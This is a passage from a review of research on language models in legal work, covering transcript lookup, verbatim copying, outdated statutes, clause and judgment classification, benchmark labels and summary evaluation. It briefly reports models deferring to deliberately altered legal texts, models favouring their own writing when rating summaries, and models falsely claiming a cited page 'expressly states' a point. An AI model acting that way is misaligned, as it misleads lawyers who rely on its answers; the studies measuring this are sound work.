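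Small changes to the prompt had large, unpredictable effects on GPT-4's scores. Putting the question before the transcript raised the score on the first task in the table from 82% to 99%, but lowered scores on seven of the eleven tasks. Adding a sentence to explain that the line numbers matter raised the score on the second task from 78% to 90%. A longer instruction to return only the requested line and nothing from neighbouring lines lowered it to 62%.

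Blair-Stanek and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest model on the smallest prompts, with 9,900 BLT examples. Its scores, which had ranged from 32% to 98% across the tasks, rose to between 98% and 100%. They tested this only on the smallest prompts, with questions generated by the same code as the training examples, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would fix the errors on long documents. On the 276 yes-or-no questions in SARA, a harder set of tax-law questions, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 54.3% to 60.9%, or 18 more correct answers. This is some evidence that better lookup helps with legal reasoning, but blind guessing would score about half, and the sample is small enough that the gain could be due to chance.

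A similar effect may have raised the scores of the two newest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The BLT data went online in November 2023, some months before their training data ended. Blair-Stanek and colleagues warn that both models may have been trained on the test answers, or may have improved by training on the much larger set of practice examples, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. The two models may also simply be better, and the study cannot separate these three explanations.

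### Why not just use a search box?

A program can find line 7 of page 69 without error, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that BLT simplifies what lawyers want from a language model. A lawyer drafting a motion may well expect the model to cite testimony proving that the plaintiff receives psychological care, but won't ask where the plaintiff says "I have therapy tomorrow". A text search for "psychological care" would miss that line. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype of this kind of software, in which a model extracts the key facts from a transcript and gives the starting and ending page and line for each.

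The argument holds for finding evidence by its meaning, but it is weaker when a lawyer can state exactly what to look for, because an ordinary search is then cheaper and more reliable.

### Lookup in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published BLT scores for a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest match to BLT's transcript tasks is *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025), which used a day of speeches in the US Congress, about 2,800 sentences and 120,000 tokens long, with start and end times for every sentence. The model received a quotation of one to ten sentences and had to return its start and end times, much as BLT asks for a page and line. McCammon tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models from each family.

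In the better layout, which put the quotation before the transcript and each sentence before its times, the six models averaged 88.1% for passages in the first third of the transcript and 79.2% for those in the last third. The obvious comparison is GPT-4o's 53% on BLT's largest transcripts, though the tasks differ and McCammon's average includes small, cheap models. Answers exactly one sentence off still made up about 5% of the total in this layout, compared with 12% to 16% when the transcript came in its raw data format with the quotation at the end.

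Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before it answered raised its score from about 89% to 95% or 96% in the best layout, and from about 37% to between 72% and 77% in the worst. Its accuracy stayed high up to roughly 400,000 tokens, then fell to about 87% at 500,000 and 84% at 900,000. In BLT, accuracy had already fallen at the first length tested above two pages. McCammon's models also seldom invented a location. When the quotation was not in the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected it 95% to 100% of the time.

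Developers often support their claims about long documents with a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides an unrelated sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows why lawyers should discount such scores. The researchers took US court opinions published after the models' training had ended and asked short questions, such as whether the court had affirmed or reversed, or whether the opinion cited a particular authority. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 66% to 87% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers imitated a haystack by shuffling the text of the opinions until it no longer made sense, the scores rose to between 81% and 96%. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, errors also increased with length about three times as fast in the normal opinions as in the shuffled ones. These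 models are old, and it is unclear whether current ones show the same gap.

A newer test on real judgments suggests that models more often find only part of an answer than miss it entirely. Some questions in Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, the Canadian test that Grok 4.3 led, asked only for the relevant excerpts from the supplied decisions. The models often identified only some of the relevant passages, and they relied on general knowledge despite instructions to use the documents.

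### Copying word for word

A model can find the right clause and still copy it incorrectly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to pick out requested clauses from contracts in US securities filings and return them exactly. One wrong character counted as failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest among the large commercial models they tried, at 56%. Three small open models scored 6% to 19%, then 90% to 99% after fine-tuning, which is very similar to BLT's result.

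The 56% figure needs some care because the task combines choosing the clause, finding its boundaries and copying it into a structured format, so a failure may be only a missing heading. The other two commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were budget versions. Stronger models did better on a related task in *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions with supporting quotations. In that study, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source exactly. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 80%, rising to 95% under looser matching, largely because it often shortens quotations with an ellipsis.

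Zhang and colleagues also looked at how the errors arise. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. While it copies, the correct token normally scores much higher than the others, but the margin narrows in two places. In the middle of a passage, a plausible substitute occasionally outscores the right word. At the end, the next sentence of the source can score slightly higher than stopping, so the model copies too much. The model can also stop too early. In one of their examples, it had to extract a complete laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, treating the full stop as the end. Stopping early in a contract may leave out an exception stated in the next sentence.

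McCammon gives an example of a stitched quotation. GPT-5 was asked to return the last three sentences of a speech, a task it completed more than 90% of the time. Here it returned three genuine sentences but left out two between them without marking the omission. The speaker's closing complaint, "That is not happening", was about a commemorative plaque, but in GPT-5's version it seems to be about something else.

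Searching the document for the quoted words immediately catches a passage that has been altered or stitched together, and McCammon recommends leaving exact matching to ordinary software. A search will not catch a quotation that stops too soon, because every word of it is in the document. Someone has to read the text after the quotation to catch that.

### Does the cited page support the point?

When the model chooses the passage itself, as in the psychological-care example, there is no exact wording to search for. Models that check such citations can miss a wrong page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, some of them corrupted by substituting a different case or the wrong page of the right case. The models caught a substituted case more easily than a wrong page. In about two thirds of the misses, the model claimed that the page "expressly states" or directly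 supports the proposition when it did not. According to the researchers, a wrong page from the same case still concerns the same dispute and often the same statute, and the models accepted that overlap as support.

It is less clear how often models give the wrong page number in their own answers about a supplied document. *AtomCite* (2026), which proposes a method for correcting page citations, describes their reliability as largely unmeasured.

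### When the pasted statute differs from the one in training

In one BLT task, Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models to quote a provision from a section of the US Code included in the prompt, which a text search could do without error. They had first made one small change that altered the provision's meaning, such as raising or lowering a number by one or turning "shall" into "may". Models sometimes returned the real wording instead of the altered wording, presumably because they had absorbed it in training.

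In 1,000 prompts of the smallest size, GPT-4-turbo did this 44 times, or 4.4%. Claude 2.1 did it 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's PaLM 2 model 4 times. The rates are low, but the error is hard to notice. A lawyer who pastes in this year's version of a statute has good reason to think the answer won't rely on outdated law, and the answer will look right to anyone who remembers the old text.

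Recent research addresses a closely related question but doesn't repeat the test. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions whose answers depend on changes to German statutes after the models' training ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but from January 2025 an email was enough. Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 fully applied the right version of the law in 14% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 5%. When software fetched the provisions in force on the relevant date and added them to the prompt, both models reached 70% to 75%.

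Supplying the current text therefore makes a very large difference, and this is the best recent evidence for doing so. In some of the remaining failures the software may have fetched the wrong provision, and in others the model may have misapplied the right one, so the figures don't show how often a 2025 model applies the old law when given the new law.

Legislatures usually publish an amendment as instructions for editing the old statute, so a lawyer who pastes in the old statute and the amending act is asking the model to apply the edits itself. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models that had to do this produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of several. Pasting an official consolidated version avoids this step.

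Models can also rely too heavily on the text they are given. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) altered the legal texts supplied with its questions, changing effective dates, for example, or the scope of an exception. The prompt allowed the models to disregard context that looked misleading. They tended to follow the altered text anyway, even where it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and larger models were more prone to this. The same deference would have earned full marks in BLT. Whether a model should defer to the pasted text depends on whether that text is the law in force, which the lawyer has to establish before pasting it.

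## Classifying legal documents and clauses

A lawyer who has found a clause may still need to know what kind of clause it is. One item in LegalBench, the collection of legal tasks behind one of the Vals AI rankings, is a contract clause that lets one party enter the other's information system at any time and copy, analyse and use whatever software, data and files are on it. The model must answer yes or no: does this clause give a party the right to audit the other's books, records or premises, to check that it is keeping to the contract? The expected answer is yes, although the word "audit" never appears in the clause. (A cautious lawyer might hesitate over that answer, since the clause doesn't mention compliance either.)

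Whole documents need sorting as well. Ukrainian court clerks register every case as civil, criminal, commercial or administrative, and a researcher can ask a model to work out that label from the decision's text. In both examples the model chooses from a fixed list.

### Prompting and scoring

A zero-shot classification prompt contains an instruction, the permitted labels (preferably with a line defining each) and the text to classify. It normally also includes a request to reply with the label alone, so that a program can compare the reply with the correct answer.

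Scoring errors can make models look much worse than they are. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. An earlier release marked Czech answers wrong whenever a model spelled them with the proper accents, and reported zero-shot accuracy of 0.3% to 74.8% on one Czech task, depending on the model. After the correction, the range was 69.8% to 93.1%. An absurdly low score is therefore a reason to read some of the raw answers before blaming the model.

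LegalBench scores most classification tasks by balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each category, because some categories are much larger than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 contract clauses, the model found 80% of the change-of-control clauses and correctly left 98% of the others unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is 89%. A model that flagged nothing would score only 50%.

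### LegalBench and its crowded top

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them assembled with the help of practising lawyers and legal scholars, and sorts them into six types of legal reasoning. In 155 of the tasks, the model picks from a fixed set of answers, so LegalBench is largely a classification test even where the subject is legal rules. The table gives an example of each type and GPT-4's average score in 2023.

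| Type of reasoning | Example | Tasks | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does a post on a legal advice forum raise a question of welfare law? | 17 | 82.9% |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for a federal class action? | 5 | 59.2% |
| Rule-conclusion | Does sales law or general contract law govern the sale of a bicycle? | 12 | 89.9% |
| Rule-application | The same tasks, but the model must explain its answer | the same 12 | 82.2% |
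| Interpretation | Does this clause contain an audit right? | 118 | 75.2% |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a judgment define a term? | 10 | 79.4% |

A legally trained person graded the explanations in the rule-application row for errors. The prompts included up to eight worked examples, so not all of these results are zero-shot.

Vals AI has since run LegalBench on about 150 models. On its leaderboard of 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 is first with 88.6%, and 83 models score between 81% and 89%. Newer models don't reliably beat older ones from the same company. GPT 5.2 scores 82.8%, below GPT 5 at 86.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.6%, below Opus 4.6 at 85.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap model, is eighth.

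The 83 models are unlikely to be almost equally good at legal work. LegalBench probably can no longer distinguish between them, and one possible reason is wrong labels. If a tenth of the expected answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%. Nobody appears to have published an audit of LegalBench's labels, but audits of similar data have found many errors.

The most thorough audit of labels is in *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026), a study of argument labelling. The task is to label each sentence of a judgment as a fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or none of these. Trained students had labelled about 4,000 sentences from Texas criminal appeals. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check the labels, then reviewed every sentence it flagged. Of the 1,058 flagged labels, 273 were wrong. Further checks by hand brought their estimate to 785 wrong labels, or 19.4% of the total.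 If these figures are right, GPT-4 was a poor auditor, since about three quarters of its flags were false alarms and it found only about a third of the errors.

On the corrected labels, five models scored between 52% and 67% zero-shot. Adding worked examples lowered all five scores. Asking for a short justification before the label raised LLaMA-3-8B from 65% to 76% and the large legal model SaulLM-54B from 67% to 73%, but lowered the other three scores. (A sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored exactly 5.41% with every prompt. Random guessing among six labels would score about 17%, so the program that read its answers was probably at fault.) These are small or older models, and a current one may well do better.

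The instructions may explain some of the errors. The students' guidelines required them to label a sentence as a rule if it cites a rule and then applies it to the case. The zero-shot prompt left this out and defined analysis as the application of law to fact, so a model that followed the prompt would mislabel such sentences. The prompt should include tie-breaking rules like this one.

Official labels can mislead in a different way. French courts publish each decision with a code for its form, and one of the codes is "other". In Ovcharov's French sample, 165 of the 787 documents had this code, but most of those 165 were ordinary judgments. No model matched the code on more than 2.4% of them. With the 165 excluded, accuracy ranged from 69% to 98%.

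The mix of tasks also makes the LegalBench average less informative. Interpretation makes up almost three quarters of the tasks, and contracts and corporate law dominate. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 31 points higher on its best type of reasoning than on its worst. Even within issue-spotting, it scored 70.6% at recognising posts about torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and over 95% for immigration, traffic and estates. These gaps are far larger than the three points or so between first and twentieth place. A firm choosing a model to sort leases therefore learns little from a one-point difference in the average.

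LegalBench is also easier than legal practice. Its texts are mostly short, because models in 2022 could read only a few pages at once, and Guha and colleagues left out questions on which reasonable lawyers might disagree.

### Have the models seen the answers before?

LegalBench has been online since 2023, and courts publish their judgments, so models may have been trained on the test material. Guha and colleagues warned from the start that some tasks might have leaked into the training data of commercial models.

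In *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025) used language models to sort 8,419 decisions by topic. A version of DeepSeek that they had trained further on the task got 82.4% right with 15 topics and 62.0% with 279. Llama 3, with prompting alone, got at most 55% right on the 15 topics. The study shows more clearly that accuracy falls as the list of topics grows than that memorisation inflates scores. Despite the title, none of the experiments checked whether the models had memorised the cases, so the study cannot show that memorisation raised any score.

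Two other researchers did test whether models were relying on memorised cases, and found little sign of it. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) used CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test on the holdings of US cases, and replaced the case names and citations with invented ones. GPT-4o's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the answer categories) fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. The replacements changed only about a tenth of each text, so a model might still have recognised the rest.

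Ovcharov compared models' accuracy on decisions dated up to 2023 and on those from 2025 onwards. All nine models did slightly worse on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memorisation had been raising scores, the models whose training ended before 2025 should have lost the most. The two known cases, both Llama models, lost 2.1 and 2.4 points, within the range of the other models' losses. Memorisation therefore seems a minor concern when the document is in the prompt. A label that appears in the document itself inflates scores much more.

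### An easy task: the type of case

In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, Ovcharov (2026) asked seven models to sort 273 Ukrainian decisions into the four case types. Zero-shot accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 98.9%, and the two best models made three mistakes each.

Including three worked examples in the prompt lowered the scores of four of the seven models, by as much as 6.2 points, but this did not recur in a larger test. *UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested the same seven models on 2,000 decisions. They scored 96.4% to 97.4% zero-shot, and adding examples raised the scores of six models by up to one point and left the seventh's unchanged.

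On other tasks, adding examples to the prompt sometimes helped a lot and sometimes hurt a lot. When models had to classify a document as a decision, resolution, sentence or ruling, examples added 9 to 18 points for six of the seven models. When they had to identify how the case ended, examples cut Qwen3 235B's score from 93.8% to 67.8% on the smaller set. No general rule is safe here, so a lawyer has to test the prompt with and without examples.

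Case type is easy to classify partly because court decisions tend to carry their own labels. A Polish judgment has the word for "judgment" at its head, and a French one opens with the name of the court. In Multi-Legal-Bench, Ovcharov wrote a simple program that searches the first 1,500 characters of a decision for the label names, without using a language model. It distinguished Dutch judgments from Dutch advisory opinions with 96% accuracy, where always giving the same answer would get 50%. Ovcharov then blanked out the label names and tested the models again on six tasks. On the Dutch task, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, which means it had been relying almost entirely on the label. Eight of the nine models scored significantly lower on at least four of the six tasks. The ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, scored significantly lower on only one, by 4.2 points.

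This experiment included the Lithuanian decisions, which also come in four types, but not the Ukrainian ones. Blanking out the labels in the Lithuanian decisions lowered the middle-ranked model's score by 14.8 points.

A high score of this kind is a good sign for a firm whose own files carry the same headings, although a keyword search might sort those files for free. It is a poor guide to how well the same model will sort client emails or scanned exhibits, which have no such headings.

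Accuracy can also fall as the documents change. On 504 Ukrainian decisions, balanced by outcome and period, Nemotron Super 3 correctly identified the outcome in 90.5% of those from before 2014 and 61.3% from 2022 onwards, after Russia's full-scale invasion. Qwen3 235B fell from 88.1% to 66.1%. Ovcharov points to martial-law procedure, new offences such as collaboration with the enemy, and a surge in military cases. Few lawyers will face such an abrupt change, but a model that sorted last year's contracts well may do worse on a new counterparty's template.

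### A hard task: rules that a court applies without naming them

French lawyers can easily find judgments that cite an article of the Civil Code by number, but judgments that apply an article without citing it are much harder to find. For example, a court that refuses to infer bad faith from growing rent arrears is applying article 2274, which presumes good faith, even if it does not cite the article.

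Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, tested whether models could tell if a passage from a judgment applied a given article. Experts answered yes for 450 of the 1,015 pairs of passages and articles (44%). Ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) answered zero-shot, and their share of yes answers ranged from 22% to 96%. Nine of the ten answered yes too often, and six of them did so for at least 84% of the pairs.

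This yes-bias inflates the usual scores. A program that always answered yes would reach an F1 of 0.61 on this test, and the best of the ten models, Qwen-2.5-32B, reached 0.66. Its published scores imply that it answered yes to roughly half of the pairs for which the correct answer was no. Training on legal text did not prevent the bias in SaulLM-7B, which answered yes 95% of the time.

The test is deliberately unfair, though. Floro and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 judge 40,566 candidate pairs, with instructions to answer no when in doubt, and kept only the pairs it accepted. Each of the 565 pairs that the experts rejected is therefore a mistake by o3, and other models are likely to make the same mistakes. When the experts checked 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, they agreed with o3 on all of them. The yes-rates therefore don't predict how these models would behave on an ordinary set of judgments,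 but they do show that models given the same passages and question can differ widely in how readily they answer yes. None of the ten is the sort of model behind ChatGPT or Claude today.

The result for o3 itself may be more useful to a practising lawyer. It scores 83.8% on LegalBench and had a strict prompt, yet the experts accepted only 44% of the yes answers they reviewed. (One of the researchers had picked those answers to cover many different articles, so the figure is approximate.)

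Lawyers found the task hard too. The two experts who labelled every pair agreed on 66.6% of them. One answered yes to 67% of the pairs and the other to 50%, so the experts, like the models, applied different thresholds. A third expert settled the 339 disputes, answering no in 93% of them. Many of these passages only described facts or repeated what a party had claimed. The models also went wrong on the disputed pairs. The best system, which combined four models with extra training on the task, reached an F1 of 0.70, and two thirds of its false positives fell on the disputed third of the pairs.

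Disagreement of this kind limits how high any score can be. The problem arose in *Validate Your Authority* (2026), which tested whether models could identify how later courts had treated a precedent. Its labels distinguish a court that criticised an earlier case from one that questioned it or disagreed with it. A model that answers "criticised" where the answer key has "disagreed with" is marked wrong, even though it has correctly identified the later court as hostile. If the lawyer only needs to know whether a case is still safe to rely on, coarser labels would serve better and would produce fewer arguable errors.

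A model that tends to answer yes can still be useful for ranking. Floro and colleagues ordered the pairs by how strongly several models agreed on yes, and 76% of the top 200 were correct. That would give a researcher a decent reading list, but it can't be relied on to find every case.

### When the category is rare

The French test had nearly as many yes cases as no cases, which is rare in legal work. In a lawsuit, for example, a party may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, and most of what it holds is irrelevant.

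Suppose 200 of a firm's 10,000 documents (2%) are relevant. Its model finds 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it flags 180 relevant documents and 980 irrelevant ones. The reviewing lawyer receives 1,160 documents, of which 15.5% are relevant (the model's precision).

Nothing has gone wrong with the model in this example. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, which is better than any score on the LegalBench leaderboard. The low precision comes from the base rate, as it did with the change-of-control clauses, and a general formula gives the size of the effect:

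precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If half the documents were relevant, the same model would have a precision of 90%. When the relevant category is rare, the false-alarm rate matters most, and a model with even a mild bias toward answering yes will overwhelm the reviewer with irrelevant documents. In the table, the number of relevant documents stays at 200 and recall stays at 90%, and only the share of irrelevant documents that the model flags changes.

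| Irrelevant documents flagged | False alarms | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 1,160 | 15.5% |
| 5% | 490 | 670 | 26.9% |
| 1% | 98 | 278 | 64.7% |

Even in the worst row, the model saves work, because the lawyer reads 1,160 documents instead of 10,000. Whether this result is acceptable depends on what happens to the 20 relevant documents the model missed.

Some models make the opposite error and neglect the rare category. In Ovcharov's UA-Legal-Bench, models predicted case outcomes from the facts alone, and the court had granted the claim in 61% of cases. Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy of the seven larger models, 62.3%, by answering "granted" almost every time. It missed every guilty verdict, while Amazon's Nova Pro found 86% of them. The earlier *Specialized or general AI?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in Chinese criminal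 cases, where models named the charge much less accurately for uncommon offences, such as obstructing an official, than for common ones like theft and fraud. In the same study, GPT-4 beat Chinese models tuned for law on most of 11 tasks.

Missed documents are also hard to notice afterwards. In the example of 10,000 documents, the 20 that the model missed are among the 8,840 it did not flag, or one in every 442. A lawyer who read 400 of the unflagged documents at random would have about a 40% chance of finding none of the 20, even though the model missed a tenth of the relevant material.

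## Summarising judgments and other legal documents

The lawyer with the supply contract may next want to know how a court dealt with similar wording without reading a sixty-page judgment. Unlike classification, where the model picks from a fixed list of answers, summarising requires it to select the important points, and many of the errors come from that selection.

A lawyer needs a summary of a judgment to state who won, what the court ordered and when, and which reasons decided the case. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of models on court work, adds to this list the statutes and precedents the court applied and the facts it found. Exceptions to a legal rule matter as much as the rule, because the client's case may fall under one. The summary must also distinguish the court's findings from the parties' arguments, which judgments report at length.

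Researchers have studied summarisation less than classification. Of the studies of legal document analysis that Kelsall and colleagues reviewed, twelve tested models on classification and five on summarisation.

### How a summary goes wrong

In an invented appeal judgment of 12 March 2025, a buyer had ended a supply contract after three late deliveries. The contract required thirty days' written notice, but the buyer had telephoned two days beforehand, so the court dismissed its appeal. The court added that a buyer need not give notice if the supplier has refused to deliver at all. It rejected the buyer's argument that the supplier had waived the notice requirement.

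| Error | Sentence in the summary | Correct position |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The court ordered the buyer to pay £40,000 in costs." | The judgment contains nothing about costs. |
| Omission | "The court dismissed the buyer's appeal on 12 March 2025." | True, but the reason is missing. |
| Reversal | "The court allowed the buyer's appeal." | The buyer lost. |
| Lost qualification | "A buyer must always give thirty days' written notice." | Not if the supplier has refused to deliver. |
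| Wrong speaker | "The supplier had waived the notice requirement." | The buyer argued this and the court rejected it. |

One example in TriBench-Ko is based on a Korean case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it. The Court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. In the benchmark's false summary, the Supreme Court agrees with the lower court and measures capacity by something like a fixed IQ threshold. The small Korean model A.X 3.1 Light accepted this summary as accurate, but that means little because it answered yes to every question in the test.

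In a second, more worrying example, Qwen3.5-9B, one of the better models in the test, accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but omitted both the evidence for it and the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court. Someone who had not read the judgment would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### Scoring a summary

The oldest automatic method counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. The usual family of measures is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), and its recall formula is:

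ROUGE-N recall = (N-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary) / (all N-word sequences in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with its reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in the text that uses it less. Suppose the reference for the invented judgment is this twenty-word sentence: "The court dismissed the appeal because the buyer had not given thirty days of written notice before terminating the contract."

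| Summary | ROUGE-1 recall | Does it follow from the judgment? | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The court allowed the appeal because the buyer had given thirty days of written notice before terminating the contract." | 18/20 = 90% | No | Both wrong |
| "The purchaser lost, since it ended the agreement without a warning in writing thirty days ahead." | 4/20 = 20% | Yes | Both right |
| "The court dismissed the appeal." | 5/20 = 25% | Yes | Outcome only |

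The first summary reverses the meaning of the case but gets by far the best score, because changing "dismissed" to "allowed" and dropping "not" loses only two of the twenty words. Counting pairs of words doesn't help much, since the reversed version still scores 15/19, or 79%, on ROUGE-2. The accurate paraphrase scores lower because it uses "purchaser" and "agreement".

The problem also occurs with real judgments. In *CourtPressGER*, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) had models write press releases about judgments of Germany's highest courts. GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B had almost the same ROUGE-1 score (0.358 and 0.357) when they worked from judgments condensed in stages. But when three annotators, one of them a licensed attorney, ranked the releases from 1 (best) to 11 (worst) without knowing who had written them, GPT-4o's average rank was 3.0 and Mistral's was 6.9.

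*Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar failure. The generative models scored only about 0.04 higher than a simple baseline on ROUGE, but an evaluation of the content showed a much larger difference. In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), three law experts rated summaries of Indian cases, and their ratings did not support the ROUGE ranking either.

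Factual-consistency software splits a summary into single claims, uses a model to judge whether the source supports each one, and reports the share that are supported. A summary that states the opposite of what the court decided would fail this check, but an accurate five-word summary that omits the court's reasons would get a perfect score, because the software checks only the claims the summary makes. To catch omissions, somebody has to list first what the summary should contain.

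Expert raters can look for both kinds of error. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), raters read the full court opinion, scored each summary from 1 to 7 on its coverage of the key facts, and said whether it favoured one side, such as the defence. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), annotators had to list the relevant citations in the judgment before they saw the model's list, so that the model's selection could not influence theirs.

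Expert time is expensive, and the samples are often tiny. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), one law graduate rated summaries of ten Indian judgments. Researchers therefore often use another model as the rater. This can work. In the German press-release study, the model's scores ranked ten systems in nearly the same order as the annotators did. But models tend to favour their own writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), five models rated summaries. On faithfulness to the source, human summaries scored 0.49 points out of 5 above Claude's when Claude's own ratings were excluded, and 0.26 above when they were included.

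### Models against people

That study is also the most recent large comparison of human and model summaries. Liu and colleagues used a prompt without examples to ask five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to summarise texts from five fields. The legal texts were EU legislation in 24 languages, for which the EU publishes official summaries. Readers recruited online, all native-level speakers of the language, rated the human and model summaries without knowing which was which. They first had to show that their ratings agreed reasonably well with those of an EU-law expert.

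Across the five fields, readers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a subset of 24 EU texts, one per language, the official summaries scored higher than the average model by 0.45 points out of 5 for informativeness and 0.38 for faithfulness. The models scored 0.05 higher for coherence and 0.10 higher for conciseness, but these differences are too small to mean much with only 24 texts.

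The models might have seen the official summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues also paid online workers to write new summaries of the same 24 texts without AI, allowing up to two hours for each. These beat the models by slightly more than the official summaries did (0.51 points for informativeness and 0.44 for faithfulness), which is surprising because the writers did not have to be lawyers. The raters didn't have to be lawyers either, so the study shows what educated readers find informative, which may differ from what a practitioner would need.

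The study of German press releases supports the same conclusion, although it tested older models. The annotators consistently ranked the courts' own releases first, and GPT-4o came next with an average rank of 2.7 when given the whole judgment. The best models' drafts seemed to need only minor edits. The ranking covered 14 cases, and Nagl and colleagues say it gives only a rough indication.

Lawyers did much worse in the first edition of VLAIR, which Vals AI published in February 2025. Law firms supplied 20 documents, each with a request for a summary and a list of the facts a good answer should include, 197 facts in all. Independent lawyers got the same instructions as the AI tools and had two weeks to answer, and they did not know they were part of a test. A model then marked each expected fact as present or missing.

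| Respondent | Expected facts included |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel | 77.2% |
| Harvey Assistant | 72.1% |
| Oliver | 62.4% |
| Vincent AI | 58.9% |
| Lawyers | 50.3% |

All four tools are legal products rather than unmodified general-purpose models, though CoCounsel and Oliver run on GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude models. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew its product from this task after seeing the written report, so the table may overstate how well such tools perform.

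Counting the expected facts in a summary measures recall. A longer summary has more chances to include each fact, and an invented sentence doesn't lower the score unless it makes an expected fact wrong. Vals AI found that longer answers tended to score higher and that the lawyers generally wrote the shortest ones. The lawyers may have judged that a client who asks for a paragraph wants a short one. CoCounsel was an exception, as its summaries were short but still covered the expected facts.

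The gap between this result and Liu's has at least two plausible causes. The EU's official summaries are finished publications, while the lawyers in the Vals test were answering a brief request with no information about who would read the answer. The Vals score also gives no credit for leaving out unimportant details. Good tools seem to include more of the facts on a checklist than a lawyer writing a quick summary does, but careful human summaries still seem better than the tools' summaries.

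The best-performing tool missed nearly a quarter of the expected facts. One task was to write a paragraph on new filing rules for investment advisers, based on a document of over 100 pages. Harvey was the only tool to give a complete answer. Most of the others left out the $5,000 threshold above which advisers must report suspicious transactions, which the client would almost certainly need to know.

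The best-known trial comparing staff with a model produced a result that is now dated. In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, had Amazon Web Services test Meta's Llama 2 on summarising submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who were not told the source of each summary scored the staff's summaries 81% and the model's 47%, according to interest.co.nz.

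iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model scored 5 and the staff 15 at finding mentions of ASIC and giving their context. At identifying recommendations on conflicts of interest, the model scored 5 and the staff 8. The trial was not fully blind, because three of the five reviewers guessed that they were reading AI output, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* quotes Amazon's warning that other models might do better. The reviewers' complaint that checking the summaries could create extra work is harder to dismiss as outdated, because a lawyer still has to check them.

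### Models leave out more than they invent

The clearest evidence on the type of error comes from long case files. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 US civil-rights lawsuits, most of them filed in 2025. Each case had many court documents, totalling about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Legal experts had already written summaries of the cases for a public website, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, spending one to four hours on each. A model compared each model's summary with the expert one on 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and any settlement.

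Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%, meaning that it included a little over half of the details in the experts' summaries. A true detail that the expert left out also lowers precision, so the other third of its statements were not necessarily invented. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten percentage points above recall.

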